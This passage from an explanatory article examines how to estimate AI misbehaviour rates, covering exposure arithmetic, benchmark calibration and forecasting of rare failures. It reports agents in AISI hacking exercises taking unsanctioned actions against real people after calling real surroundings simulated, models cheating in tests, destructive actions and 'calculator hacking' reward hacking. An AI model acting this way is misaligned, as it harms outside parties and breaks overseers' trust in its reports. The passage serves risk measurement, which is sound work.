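However, a model can be wrong about what is real. In earlier incidents, models from other developers described parts of their surroundings as simulated when they were not, and then went beyond their assignment. AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models and reported that, in 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and Sol took 2. These counts do not show that Mythos 5 is eight and a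 half times as likely to misbehave, because one run can contain several actions and a rate depends on how many runs each model had.

### Better behaviour and greater risk

Even a ratio that carries over perfectly applies to one action at a time. The number of harmful events also depends on exposure:

expected events = misbehaviour per action × number of actions

In this invented example, a new model misbehaves 30 times less often than the old one, but people use it for 100 times as many actions.

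| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour per million actions | 300 | 10 |
| Actions per year | 1 million | 100 million |
| Expected events per year | 300 | 1,000 |

The number of events more than triples. At the ratio of 0.47 from OpenAI's coding tasks, Astra would produce as many serious events as Sol if it did only about 2.1 times as much work.

Anthropic made a similar point in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, quoted in *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*. The company calls the model its best-aligned to date "by a significant margin", but says it probably also carries the "greatest alignment-related risk" of any it has released.

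Tests provide some support for the first claim. *Overview*, part of an unofficial guide to the system card, reports that the rate of destructive actions fell from 25% to 0.8% over two generations, a 31-fold reduction. In AISI's hacking exercises, Mythos Preview cheated least often of five models, in 7.8% of runs compared with 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

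For the second claim, Anthropic used the analogy of a mountain guide, which Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes. Climbers hire experienced guides to lead them carefully into dangerous places. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, from the same unofficial guide as the figures on destructive actions, lists three reasons why the risk rises:

- A more capable model does more damage when it acts badly, especially if it is very good at hacking.
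- It chooses complicated methods that people find harder to check.
- People have an incentive to supervise it less.

These reasons are mostly about what happens after a model misbehaves, so the calculation needs two more factors:

expected harm = actions × misbehaviour per action × chance that nobody stops it × harm if nobody does

Smaller changes can therefore combine to outweigh a 30-fold improvement in behaviour. If a model takes ten times as many actions, and each misbehaviour is twice as likely to go unnoticed and does five times the damage, the effect is the same as a 100-fold increase in use, because 10 × 2 × 5 = 100.

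Anthropic's two claims are consistent, but both are relative. The risk from Mythos Preview could be the greatest so far and still be small. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic also clarified that some of the report's reasoning about risk covered only failures similar to those already found in Mythos Preview, not all future alignment risks.

Astra does better in most tests, but it is also more capable. In Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI's researchers report that Astra broke into a well-protected simulated company network in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. The network had no human defenders and AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, so the result does not show that Astra could do this to a real company. But if Astra attacked a target outside its assignment, it would probably be more likely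 than Sol to succeed.

### Estimating the absolute rate

To predict how many harmful events will occur, a developer needs the rate of misbehaviour in use as well as the ratio. AI researchers often present test results as if they were that rate. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on the share of tests passed or failed. The paper criticises benchmark developers for treating these shares as probabilities of unsafe behaviour, usually without a margin of error, and recommends calling them observed frequencies instead.

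They also propose weighting each result by how common the situation is in real use:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

In one example, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. In a public collection of real chats, self-harm requests made up 0.05% of the total and hate or toxicity requests made up 0.14%. At these rates, the model would comply with about 1 harmful request about self-harm and 7 involving hate or toxicity in every 100,000 requests. It complied with hate or toxicity requests 2.2 times as often as self-harm requests in the tests, but weighting the results by how common each type is in real chats raises the ratio to about 6.

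The weighted figures still depend on the assumption that a model refuses real requests as often as test requests of the same kind. They also do not measure harm. Yu and colleagues warn that "halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve actual harm", and the same caution applies to ratios. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled justification for the levels.

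Tests may record no cases of the rarest behaviour, which leaves nothing to weight. OpenAI's monitor has a higher grade for misbehaviour that forms part of a broader plan, but it gave that grade to neither Astra nor Sol in the 54,218 coding tasks, so the ratio of their rates is undefined. By the 3/n bound, each model's rate is below about 1 in 18,000, which would still allow up to 55 such events in a day of a million tasks.

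Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures that a test is too small to show. A language model can give different answers to the same query, so even a query that seems harmless may have a small chance of producing a harmful answer. The researchers call this chance the elicitation probability, p. For some behaviours, they can calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, without waiting for a harmful answer to appear.

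They then look at the most dangerous queries. If p is the elicitation probability of the worst query in n, they find that −log p shrinks by roughly the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a p of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has a p of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or by a third. If the pattern continues, the forecasts are:

| Number of queries | Exponent | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
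|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |

The method fits a straight line to the ten highest values of −log(−log p) in the test and extends it. In a trial on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances, forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Over a wider range of test sizes, including tests with only 100 queries, the average error was a factor of about 50. Forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, which would give a developer false confidence.

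Ten data points are few, and another set of test queries could give a different line. The method also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. That assumption fails for tests built to provoke misbehaviour, which is also why a ratio between two models is often unreliable. Jones and colleagues extended their forecasts by up to a factor of 1,000, but real use can require a much larger extension. They note that widely used models answer billions of queries a day, at least a million times as many as a test of 1,000.

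Simulated deployment avoids the long extrapolation by using a large sample of real conversations. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI found that its predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. Their worst error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task as intended. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, or 21 times as many. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as in how the model's tools responded. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

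The researchers also compared their simulation-based forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the simplest alternative, assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as with the previous model. The simulation-based forecasts did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but their average score over all 20 categories was no better.
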